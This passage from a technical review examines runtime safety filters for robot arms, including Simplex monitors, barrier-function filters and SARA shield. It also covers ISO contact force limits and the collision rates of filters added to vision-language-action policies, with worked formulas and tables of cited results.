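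The check has to cover the whole movement, because testing the arm only at separate points along its path could miss a collision between those points. *LARC* (2026) covers the whole movement for static obstacles by computing an enclosure that contains every position a link occupies during an interval. It starts with the entire movement as one interval and divides it only where the result is inconclusive. If an interval is still inconclusive after the maximum number of divisions, *LARC* does not certify the movement.

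*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verification methods for robot policies, describes a method that does some of this work before the robot runs. It computes everywhere the robot could reach while following any plan from a fixed family, allowing for tracking errors. Every plan ends in a stop, so if no new plan passes the check, the robot finishes the previous one and stands still.

### The barrier filter: the smallest change to the command

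Simplex and the shield either accept the policy's command or replace it. A barrier filter can change it slightly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It starts from a function h(x) of the machine's state x, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the tool, the braking inequality supplies one:

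h = d − vt − v²/(2a).

Here h is the spare distance in metres. If it never falls below zero, the tool can always stop before the plane.

The filter could simply require h not to decrease once it reaches zero, but this would have no effect until the last moment. Instead, it limits how fast h may shrink at every point:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With plenty of spare distance, h can shrink quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it there.

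Let u be the tool's acceleration towards the plane. Then ḣ = −v − u(t + v/a), and the condition becomes an upper limit on u:

u ≤ (αh − v)/(t + v/a).

In every control period, the filter finds the u that minimises (u − u_policy)², subject to this upper limit and to what the motors can deliver. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. When there is only one acceleration to choose, the filter passes the policy's command unchanged if it is below the limit and otherwise uses the limit itself. An arm with several joints needs a solver, because the filter has to find the smallest combined change to the policy's command.

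The table gives the resulting acceleration when the tool is 100 mm from the plane and the policy commands 5 m/s² towards it. Negative values mean braking.

| Speed | Simplex or shield | Barrier filter, α = 10 per second | Barrier filter, α = 50 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m/s | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 0.50 m/s | +5 | +1.8 | +5 |
| 0.70 m/s | +5 | −1.7 | +5 |
| 0.90 m/s | +5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| 0.95 m/s | −5 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

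The choice of h matters more than the choice of α. The distance d doesn't work as h on its own, because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration, which is what the filter adjusts. A common remedy, called a high-order barrier function, is to add a second condition that keeps the first one true. For the tool, the first condition could be v ≤ βd, where β is another constant, and the second would limit the acceleration so that this continues to hold.

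The new condition may require more braking than the arm can produce. With β = 10 per second, the tool may approach at 1 m/s when it is 100 mm away, but it must then brake at 10 m/s² to stay within v ≤ βd. That is twice the arm's maximum, so the quadratic program has no solution. A β of about 7 avoids the problem at this distance but limits the tool to 0.7 m/s, below the 0.95 m/s that the braking inequality permits.

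### What the guarantees assume

Each method comes with a proof, and the proofs share most of their assumptions.

They assume a model of the machine whose error has a known bound. If a heavy part in the gripper reduces the arm's braking to 4 m/s² but the model uses 5 m/s², a tool that starts its stop from 0.95 m/s, 100 mm from the plane, will overshoot the plane by 22 mm. When the range of error is known, designers can plan for the worst case within it. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how barrier functions behave when the real dynamics differ from the model. Hobbs and colleagues give a version of the quadratic program in which the condition must hold for every disturbance in a bounded set.

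A safety monitor can fail to hold a robot within its limit when the monitor's model is incomplete. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) injected steering faults into a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of a path. A Simplex monitor checked each command by predicting one 50 ms control period ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs using the monitor's own model, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With the same one-period prediction, the real robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and actuator delay.

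Predicting 15 periods (0.75 s) ahead kept the real robot within 0.7 m in every test. But Jäger and colleagues found the 15-period value by trial, so the evidence that the physical robot stays within the 1 m limit comes from tests rather than from the proof.

The proofs also assume a safe start, because they work by induction. They don't cover an arm that someone switches on with its tool already past the plane. The same problem arises if the limit changes during a movement. If the tool is 100 mm from the plane and approaching at 0.95 m/s when the plane moves 20 mm closer, the arm can't stop in time.

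Every method needs a reliable state estimate. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to 10 mm, the controller has to subtract 10 mm from it, which lowers the highest speed only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.90 m/s. This works only if the error stays within 10 mm. When a camera system fails to detect a person, the error has no such bound. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by applying the Simplex idea to perception, where a machine-learning component and a safety component cooperate.

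A safe correction must exist, and the actuators must be strong enough to carry it out. Most arms can meet the first requirement by stopping, if standing still is safe. A barrier filter may have no safe correction available, because its limits can conflict. One limit might require the tool to brake at 3 m/s² or more, while another forbids braking above 2 m/s² because something is approaching from behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance that such conflicts, including conflicts with the actuator limits, cannot arise in a given region. Its main results are for linear systems, but the equations of a multi-joint arm are not linear. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready in case no correction satisfies all the limits.

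Finally, the policy must have no path around the monitor. If its software can write directly to the motor drivers, even a perfect monitor can't block a dangerous command. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) separate the policy from the motor outputs with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs isolated systems on one computer. The neural network runs under Linux in one system, and the other contains the sensors, motor outputs, monitor and fallback. The network can only send suggestions across, and the monitor can switch to the fallback if a suggestion is late or dangerous. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a rover, and warn that designers have to measure and allow for the delay between the two systems.

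### What each method costs in performance

A monitor that intervenes too early slows the robot, and people may switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during development of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, one pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to disable it. The engineers had test pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to set the automatic manoeuvre to begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An alert pilot would already have acted by then.

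How much Simplex restricts the learned policy depends largely on how much of the fallback's true safe set the designers can prove safe. If they can prove only part of it, the monitor switches to the fallback early. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the proven region by computing a separate region for each range of path curvature, so that the restrictions for a sharp bend don't apply to a gentle one. They also use two fallback settings. At 1.0 m/s the fallback can recover from a wider range of states, and at 1.5 m/s it recovers faster.

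In simulation, the monitor switched at an average of 0.41 m from the path with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one. With both available, it switched later, at 0.44 m, and recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the slower fallback alone. On the real robot, the monitor took 0.028 ms per decision, and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms period.

On the real robot, with a prediction of ten periods, each fallback used alone kept the robot within the 1 m limit, but the combination exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues link these violations to switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Longer predictions restored the margin but made the controller switch earlier.

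Requiring a robot to be able to stop within a fixed time can also slow it when it has plenty of room. Model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short time ahead, often requires each plan to end in a safe set. The easiest safe set to find is standstill. If each plan must end at standstill within 100 ms and the arm brakes at 5 m/s², the arm can never exceed 0.5 m/s, even with no obstacle nearby. The shield avoids this limit because it can simulate the whole stop, however long it takes.

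In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement by defining wider classes of safe sets, which the robot may leave for a limited number of steps as long as it can return. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their controllers violated fewer constraints than existing methods, with similar accuracy and computing time. They also ran one of the controllers on a real arm. They note that a learned approximation of a safe set generally loses the formal guarantee, and that this can happen even when the approximation lies entirely inside the true set. Their controllers therefore include a procedure for aborting safely when planning fails.

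The designer of a barrier filter largely determines how much it restricts the policy by choosing α. A low value makes the robot brake early and gently, while a high value gives the policy more freedom but requires harder braking later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds the same adjustment to filters that start from a precomputed safe set, which typically intervene only at the set's edge. The paper also offers a faster learned approximation, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

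Hobbs and colleagues say barrier filters eliminate the chatter that comes from switching controllers, but Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' drawbacks, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, since the filter's output varies smoothly with the state but a noisy state estimate does not change smoothly. A low α would reduce this chatter by keeping the tool away from the edge.

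Lunardi and colleagues point out that a policy trained without regard to safety may trigger the fallback often. Training it with the fallback in place doesn't necessarily help. Phan and colleagues trained inverted-pendulum controllers by replacing each dangerous action with a safe one and training on the replacement, and the finished controllers produced dangerous actions in all 1,000 test runs. When they penalised the dangerous action instead, the controllers produced none.

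The methods also differ in how easily the limit can be changed, which matters if a signed credential sets it. Jäger and colleagues' safe regions are specific to the 1 m limit, and computing them for one fallback setting took about 100 minutes on a laptop. A credential that tightened the limit to 0.8 m would require a new computation before the proof applied. A shield that verifies each movement as it happens can use the new limit in its next check.

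## Does a fixed speed or force limit make contact safe?

A robot that works beside people will sometimes touch them, by accident or because the task requires it. Helixar Labs' sample credential would set fixed limits of 0.25 m/s and 50 N on such contact. But the harm an arm does at 0.25 m/s also depends on the mass behind the contact, the part of the body it hits, the shape of the surface, and whether the person can move away.

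### What the standards require

Part 1 of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added rules for robots that work alongside people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) moved most of those rules into Part 2. It also no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be checked for safe collaboration. For example, the same arm might handle hot metal bolts in one cell and boxes of paper tissues in another.

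The standard has two main approaches to people near a moving robot. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot stops before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person, as long as the contact stays below a limit for that part of the body. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the 2025 edition makes the rules for collaborative applications a binding part of the standard. But the numerical contact limits are still guidance, because ISO labels their annex "informative". The annex on separation distances is "normative", so a robot cell has to follow it to comply.

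The technical specification (ISO, 2016) remains current. ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2022, then marked it for revision in June 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 23 June 2025 as the start of work on replacing the specification's biomechanical thresholds. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 standard repeats the specification's contact limits unchanged.

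Those limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. They are therefore limits on pain, which normally begins before injury. The specification classes sustained contact as quasi-static and an impact lasting less than half a second as transient. It doubles the limits for transient contact, except on the face, skull and forehead.

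### How hard a moving arm hits

Zanella and colleagues derive the specification's force formula from a model with two masses and a spring. The arm is a mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a mass m_H at rest. The tissue between them is a spring with stiffness k, the force needed per unit of compression. On contact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so that speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H), and the kinetic energy has fallen by ½μv², where

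μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is now in the spring, which stores F²/(2k) when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists values for each body part, including an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for a hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for a chest. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, calculate 10.87 kg for an unloaded UR10e. A gripper and part weighing about 4 kg together would bring this to about 15 kg.

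If that arm hits a free hand at 0.25 m/s, the reduced mass is 0.577 kg and the force is

0.25 × √(0.577 × 75,000) ≈ 52 N.

For the chest, the reduced mass is 10.9 kg and the force is about 131 N. If the person can't move away, for example because their hand is against a table, Zanella and colleagues treat m_H as infinite, so the reduced mass is the arm's full 15 kg.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Limit, sustained contact | Force at 0.25 m/s, free | Force at 0.25 m/s, clamped |
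|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 52 N | 265 N |
| Forearm | 2 kg | 40 N/mm | 160 N | 66 N | 194 N |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 140 N | 131 N | 153 N |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | 126 N | 265 N |
| Lower leg | 75 kg | 60 N/mm | 130 N | 217 N | 237 N |

The arm can therefore stay within the credential's speed limit and still exceed its force limit on every body part in the table. This assumes that the 50 N limit applies to contact with people, which the credential does not specify. To keep the force to 50 N, the arm would have to slow to 0.24 m/s for a free hand, 0.10 m/s for the chest and less than 0.05 m/s for a clamped hand. The gateway would not detect the conflict, since a command that declares 0.2 m/s and 20 N is within both limits.

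A 50 N limit is stricter than the published limit in every row, so 131 N on the chest would not necessarily hurt. But the published limit for the face is 65 N even for a brief impact, and at 0.25 m/s the arm would hit the face with nearly twice that force.

Measuring the force doesn't solve the problem, because the peak comes too soon. In the two-mass model, it arrives after (π/2)√(μ/k), which is 4.4 ms for the free hand and 33 ms for the chest. A UR10e with a 2 ms control cycle would have about two cycles to detect the hand and slow a 15 kg mass. Thumm and colleagues note that robots that stop after detecting contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak much. Stopping mainly limits the sustained force that follows.

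The speed in the formula is also the relative speed of the arm and the person, so no limit on the robot's speed can prevent the force caused by the person's own movement. If someone's hand hits a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, the formula gives 333 N.

### How well the formula predicts real impacts

Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four commercial arms, including a UR10e. Each arm struck a measuring device that imitated the stiffness of a clamped hand. They calculated the speeds from the formula and the hand's 280 N limit for brief contact, treating the hand as unable to move. At 0.28 m/s, the UR10e produced 316 N at a central position in its workspace and 230 N at one farther out. A Techman TM5 produced 427 N at the same speed at its central position.

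The formula kept the UR10e within the limit at only one of the two positions, although the speed was the same at both. One reason is that the specification's mass estimate ignores the arm's pose. A more detailed calculation uses the arm's current joint angles to find the reflected mass, which is the mass a person would feel in a particular direction. Zanella and colleagues show that the reflected mass can be larger or smaller than the estimate. When it is larger, a speed limit based on the estimate is too high.

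Thumm and colleagues call the specification's mass estimate incorrect and recommend using the reflected mass. But doing so increased the contact forces in one of Kirschner and colleagues' tests. For a Franka Emika arm, the reflected mass was 2.9 kg, compared with the specification's estimate of 5.54 kg, which raised the permitted speed from 0.40 to 0.55 m/s. The measured forces on the clamped hand rose from 289 and 228 N to 413 and 347 N, both above the 280 N limit. A better mass estimate can't correct for everything else that affects a clamped impact, such as how quickly the arm detects the contact and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues instead recommend maps of measured forces for each arm.

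They also found that the specification defines its two kinds of contact inconsistently, because it combines how long a contact lasts with whether the person can move away. Suppose an arm hits a hand against a table, detects the collision and retreats within half a second. The 280 N limit might apply because the contact is brief, or the 140 N limit might apply because the hand is clamped. The clamped hand in the table above receives 265 N, which is within the first limit but exceeds the second.

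Measurement avoids the formula's errors but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find an acceptable speed for one contact point and one body part, and estimate 5.22 hours for three points and two body parts. They say the force limits need validating again whenever the robot cell changes. Signed credentials let an issuer write a new limit for each job in moments, but this advantage is weaker because showing that a higher speed is safe may take most of a working day.

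### What a robot gains by knowing whom it might hit

A robot without information about the person has to move slowly enough for the worst-case contact to be safe. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka arm with no gripper or load. If the arm might hit a face, the limit is 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if it might clamp the face. If the robot has information that it could only hit a free hand, and uses its reflected mass to set the limit, the average limit is 2.2 m/s. For the 15 kg arm, the same worst-case calculation gives 0.13 m/s for a free face and 0.06 m/s for a clamped one, so the credential's 0.25 m/s is too fast for both.

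SARA shield is the later version of Thumm and colleagues' trajectory shield, which permits contact. It recovers some of the lost speed by working out which contacts are possible during each movement. Like the earlier version, it checks each short step together with a stop. For each robot link, body part and time interval, one of the following must be true:

- The link can't reach the body part.
- Contact is possible, but the link can't clamp the body part, and the link's kinetic energy is below the threshold for free contact.
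- The link could clamp the body part, but its kinetic energy is below the threshold for clamped contact.

A robot can clamp a person against a fixed object, such as a table, or between two of its own links. The shield treats clamping as possible wherever the space the person could occupy overlaps a fixed object or a second link, unless the gap is wider than the body part or every point on the link is moving away from the surface. One end of a rotating link can move away from a table while the other end swings towards it, so checking only the nearest point is not enough. If two body parts might touch, such as one hand resting on the other, the shield treats them as a single part with their combined thickness and the lower of their two thresholds.

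The thresholds also depend on the shape of the tool:

| Tool shape | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Chest, clamped | Chest, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J | 1.6 J | 1.6 J |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 2.0 J | 0.05 J | 0.5 J |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J | 0.2 J |
| Sheet | 0.11 J | 0.9 J | 0.11 J | 0.5 J |

A 15 kg mass moving at 0.25 m/s has 0.47 J of kinetic energy. That is just below the threshold for a blunt tool against a hand, but more than 20 times the threshold for clamping the hand with an edge. The arm would have to slow to about 0.05 m/s to meet the edge threshold.

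A heavy robot can exceed the force limits at 0.25 m/s, and even a light one can injure someone with a sharp tool. Thumm and colleagues therefore reject the idea, which they attribute to the final draft of the 2025 standard, that contact below that speed is always safe.

Their own thresholds are odd in places. They allow a wedge to hit a free hand with 2.0 J but a blunt tool with only 0.49 J, because the blunt values come from the ISO draft's pain-based limits, while the values for free contact with sharp tools come from injury experiments. Applying those experiments to people also requires assuming that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claw. For the face, the blunt threshold of 0.11 J corresponds to about 128 N at the stiffness in the earlier table, roughly twice the 65 N limit listed there.

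### What SARA shield assumes about people

SARA shield needs measurements of where the person is. Thumm and colleagues assume that these measurements have a bounded error and delay, and that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. Their experiments used a motion-tracking system. They suggest laser scanners or depth cameras could also work, but the guarantee would still depend on those bounds. The shield also needs a map of every fixed object that could clamp someone. Thumm and colleagues also assume that body parts are no thicker than those of 95% of people, so someone has to tell the system when a particularly large person is working nearby.

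The shield accounts for the person's movement when it predicts where contact could happen, but not when it calculates the energy of that contact. For that step, Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so the relative speed is no higher than the robot's own. If someone reaches quickly into the arm's path, the impact can carry more energy than the shield calculated.

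### The speed gains and the impact tests

To measure the gain in speed, Thumm and colleagues recorded 30 trials in which six people each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks, solving a puzzle and tightening screws, for three minutes per task. They then simulated a robot making pick-and-place movements in the same workspace and measured how much of its path it completed under each safety method, relative to an unrestricted robot.

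| Method | Path completed, blunt tool | Computation per check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms |
| Stop before any possible contact (the earlier shield) | 59.2% | 0.15 ms |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | 1.00 ms |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | 0.36 ms |
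| SARA shield | 92.6% | 0.41 ms |

With SARA shield, the robot completed 2.4 times as much of the path as it did under the fixed limit of 0.25 m/s. Distinguishing free contacts from clamped ones accounts for about 10 percentage points of the gain. With sharp tools, the robot still completed 92.5% of the path because most of the possible contacts were free.

The robot stood still during these recordings, so the people had no reason to avoid it or adjust to it. Thumm and colleagues also ran the shield, with a control cycle of about 6 ms, on a real Schunk arm that moved while a user worked beside it. SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for the earlier shield, so people's reactions to a moving robot don't seem to have changed the result much.

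In separate tests, the arm struck a force-measuring device that imitated five clamped body parts. The team made five measurements for each combination of body part and tool shape, using four shapes, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so these tests didn't cover tracking errors. No ISO standard provides force limits for sharp tools, so the team had calculated those limits from the shield's own energy thresholds. The results for sharp tools therefore confirm that the arm stayed within the chosen energy, but not that this energy is low enough to avoid injuring skin.

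To test free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and a tracking system measured how high it swung. The pendulum always gained less energy than the shield's threshold. This doesn't establish that the arm's full kinetic energy was below the threshold, because the pendulum may have gained only part of it. Thumm and colleagues found that the pendulum gained much less than the permitted energy at higher speeds, possibly because the collisions were less elastic than they had assumed.

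SARA shield limits only the initial impact. The robot needs a separate reaction to release the person afterwards. In the clamping tests, the arm used a force sensor and reacted within 100 ms. The current design is for fixed arms, and Thumm and colleagues leave mobile robots and humanoids for future work.

### A fixed energy cap for intended contact

Sometimes the robot has to touch the person to do its job. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to take small objects from a person's open palm. Training in simulation rewarded the policy for reaching the object and for keeping the force on the hand below 50 N. With only the reaching reward, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded 50 N, compared with 0.2% after adding the force reward and two rewards for smooth movement.

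On a real UR3e, Mulkana and colleagues added a barrier filter that capped the kinetic energy of the gripper end of the arm at 0.30 J. They used an effective mass of 0.93 kg, so the highest permitted speed was

√(2 × 0.30/0.93) ≈ 0.80 m/s.

If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it to 0.80 m/s and keeps the direction. When the mass and energy cap are fixed, this is a fixed speed limit, which a credential could contain.

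Twelve people took part in 360 handovers with five objects in two positions. The wrist sensor recorded less than 10 N on the hand in every trial and less than 7 N in 95% of them. The force clearly depended on the object's shape, with a cylinder and a screw producing the highest forces and a cube the lowest.

Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy cap also keeps the contact force below 50 N, but the formula gives about 133 N for a 0.93 kg mass hitting a free hand at 0.80 m/s. The speed would have to be about 0.30 m/s to keep the force to 50 N. The 0.93 kg mass also looks low, since the specification's estimate for a Franka arm without a gripper is about 5.5 kg. At 0.80 m/s, a 5.5 kg mass would have about 1.8 J of kinetic energy, six times the cap.

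The low forces in the trials therefore can't come from the cap alone. The policy had learned to approach gently. The participants had been told to be careful, and some made small adjustments to help the robot pick up the object. Mulkana and colleagues compared the policy with and without the filter only in simulation, so the trials don't show how much the filter contributed on the real arm.

### What an issuer can fix in advance

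An issuer can fix anything that stays the same throughout a job, including the tool's shape, the heaviest load, the positions of tables and walls, and the thresholds for each part of the body. The issuer can also sign a single speed limit if it is low enough for the worst case. For the 15 kg arm, this would be about 0.06 m/s if a blunt tool could clamp someone's face, or 0.05 m/s if the tool had an edge. Both figures depend on the mass estimate and the force formula, so someone would have to check them on the real arm.

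To move the arm faster than this, the controller needs live data on the arm's pose and speed, where the person is, which parts of the body the arm could reach, and whether it could clamp them. A signed force limit is still useful for a steady push, which the controller can measure and reduce.

The issuer could instead set energy thresholds for each body part in the credential, and the controller could convert them into a speed limit as the arm and the person move. These thresholds would apply only to the tool the issuer had in mind. If a worker replaced a blunt gripper with one that had an exposed edge, the threshold for a clamped hand would fall from 0.49 to 0.02 J. The details that identify the robot in HDP-P's sample would all stay the same.

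## How well do runtime filters protect robots run by learned policies?

SARA shield relied on a motion-tracking system to locate people. A robot run by a VLA often has only cameras, so its software has to identify and locate hazards from images. Researchers have tested most filters for such robots in simulation, with household objects as the hazards. These filters can prevent more than half of the collisions, but many still occur, even when the filter comes with a mathematical proof.

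### A filter for the gripper, wrist and forearm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a barrier filter to the vision-language-action (VLA) model π0.5 without retraining it. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and depth measurements give its position and size. The filter represents this hazard as one ellipsoid. Five more ellipsoids cover part of the arm, three along the forearm and two on the gripper and wrist. Every 50 ms, the filter makes the smallest change to the VLA's command that satisfies a barrier condition for each of the five. Tracking software follows the hazard in the images and moves its ellipsoid every fifth control period, keeping the original shape and orientation.

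In the simulated tests, a Franka arm did tabletop tasks next to a hazard that was not part of the task. The hazard stood still or moved at 50 mm/s in a circle of 25 mm radius, back and forth over 300 mm, or in one direction for 50, 150 or 300 mm before stopping. Agarwal ran 624 episodes in each of these six conditions and counted a collision whenever something displaced the hazard by more than 1 mm.

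The tests included two earlier filters. AEGIS, from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers only the end effector (the gripper end of the arm) with a single ellipsoid and estimates the hazard's position once, at the start. OSCBF, which Morton and Pavone (2025) introduced in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, covers the whole arm with spheres and corrects the joint torques. These are the averages over the six conditions:

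| Method | Collision | Task completed | Completed without collision | Collision with recorded arm contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% | 53.85% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% | 31.86% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% | 23.61% |
| Multi-link filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% | 13.17% |

The multi-link filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS. It also completed more tasks without a collision, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with OSCBF depends partly on how the test was set up. OSCBF's spheres don't reach the open fingertips, and Agarwal used its published settings without tuning them. When a larger sphere replaced the hazard's ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300 mm one-way condition was 25.80%, not significantly different from the multi-link filter's 22.44%.

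The remaining collisions were also milder. In scenes with a stationary hazard, the unfiltered arm pushed the hazard a median of 147.7 mm. When the filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm, the median was 32.5 mm in the collisions that still happened.

The filter needs little computing time. On a laptop processor, 99% of its calculations finished within 2.2 ms, and the control period is 50 ms. The VLA took about 177 ms on the laptop's graphics processor to produce each chunk of ten actions.

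Agarwal also tested the filter on an SO-101, a small physical arm, in four placement tasks with four episodes each. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. A person moved the hazard by hand and there were few episodes, so the trial supports the direction of the simulated result more than its size.

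### Why collisions remain despite a proof

The proof for the multi-link filter assumes that the hazard is stationary, that its shape and the arm's state are known exactly, that the arm starts in a safe state, and that a correction is always available and acts continuously. The tests did not meet all of these assumptions, and Agarwal treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

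AEGIS also has a safety proof but still allowed collisions in tests. Hu and colleagues prove that the end effector will not hit the obstacle if the software identifies the right obstacle and if one ellipsoid fully encloses the obstacle and another fully encloses the end effector. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built that places everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path. The arm collided in 31.1% of episodes with the filter and 82.9% without it. Agarwal later ran AEGIS on the same benchmark and measured a collision rate of 30.75%.

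Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors. The software sometimes chose the wrong obstacle or misplaced it, and sometimes underestimated the obstacle's size while cleaning up the depth data. AEGIS discards the 20% of depth points farthest from the obstacle's centre as likely outliers. If some of those points belong to the obstacle, the ellipsoid may not enclose all of it, in which case the proof no longer applies. Links behind the end effector also caused occasional collisions, because AEGIS does not constrain them.

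To measure the effect of perception, Agarwal gave the multi-link filter increasingly accurate information in the 300 mm one-way condition:

| Information about the hazard | Collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Estimated shape, position fixed at the start | 30.29% |
| Estimated shape, motion tracked by camera | 22.44% |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape and true motion | 18.43% |

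The fixed-position and tracked runs used different text prompts for the detector, so tracking may not account for the whole difference between them. But exact information removed only four of the remaining 22 percentage points, so better cameras alone would not prevent most of these collisions.

Some of the remaining collisions may come from the elbow and upper arm, which the filter doesn't guard because they have no ellipsoids. In tests with a stationary hazard, extending the filter from the end effector to the wrist and forearm lowered the collision rate from 31.31% to 25.19%. With exact information about the hazard, the same extension lowered it from 21.94% to 14.44%.

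The filter also only approximates how the guarded links will move. A Franka arm has seven joints, but the VLA's command specifies only six numbers for the gripper's motion, so the arm can make the same gripper movement while its other links move differently. The filter assumes the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded movement, but the simulated arm's own controller may use others. The problem grows when engineers move a policy between robots. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *CrossSafe* that the same gripper path can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another because their link lengths and joint axes differ. They train one filter on several two-armed robots and give it the position and velocity of every link. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions on a robot they had left out of training.

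Updating the hazard's position only periodically had little effect on collisions in Agarwal's tests. At 50 mm/s, the hazard moved 12.5 mm between updates, much less than the camera tracker's position error of about 48 to 50 mm. Updating in every control period brought no measurable benefit, and collisions rose clearly only when Agarwal lengthened the interval to 40 periods, or two seconds. But the hazard in these tests was slow. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the speed that SARA shield allows for, would travel 400 mm between updates at the original interval.

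Adding margin does not help when the filter protects the wrong object. In 6 of the 624 episodes in the 300 mm one-way condition, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected a different object. The average collision rate was 22.44% with or without a corrected description for the detector, so this failure could not be seen in the average.

### Attention, language and Simplex

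Other designs choose the hazard differently or don't recognise objects at all. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the VLA's own attention to find the object it is reaching for and treats everything else as an obstacle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) lets a user state the restriction in words, such as "avoid the milk box". Jäger and colleagues put their Simplex controller around a behaviour-cloned policy, a neural network they trained to imitate a person driving the robot.

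| Design | Guarded quantity | Learned part of the safety layer | Result | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-guided | Distance from the end effector to every object except the target | Object detection and choice of target | Collisions with moving obstacles: 76% without the filter, 27% with it | None |
| Language-conditioned | Distance from the whole arm to the named objects, or which block to grasp | Safety estimate and replacement actions | Collisions in pick-and-place: 76% without, 46% with | None |
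| Simplex | Sideways distance from a path | None | At most 0.41 m, against a limit of 1 m | Three runs of a wheeled robot |

These percentages come from different tasks and cannot rank the designs against one another.

The attention-guided filter, KNOWS, uses one of the attention heads in π0.5. An attention head is a part of the network that weights some regions of the image more than others, and this one usually gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to handle. KNOWS updates the positions of all objects in every control period. Its 27% collision rate in the table is the average over four groups of tasks. A version that fixed one obstacle's position at the start collided in 71% of the same episodes. When the obstacles stood still, that version collided less often than KNOWS (21% against 27%), but it took the obstacle's outline directly from the simulator.

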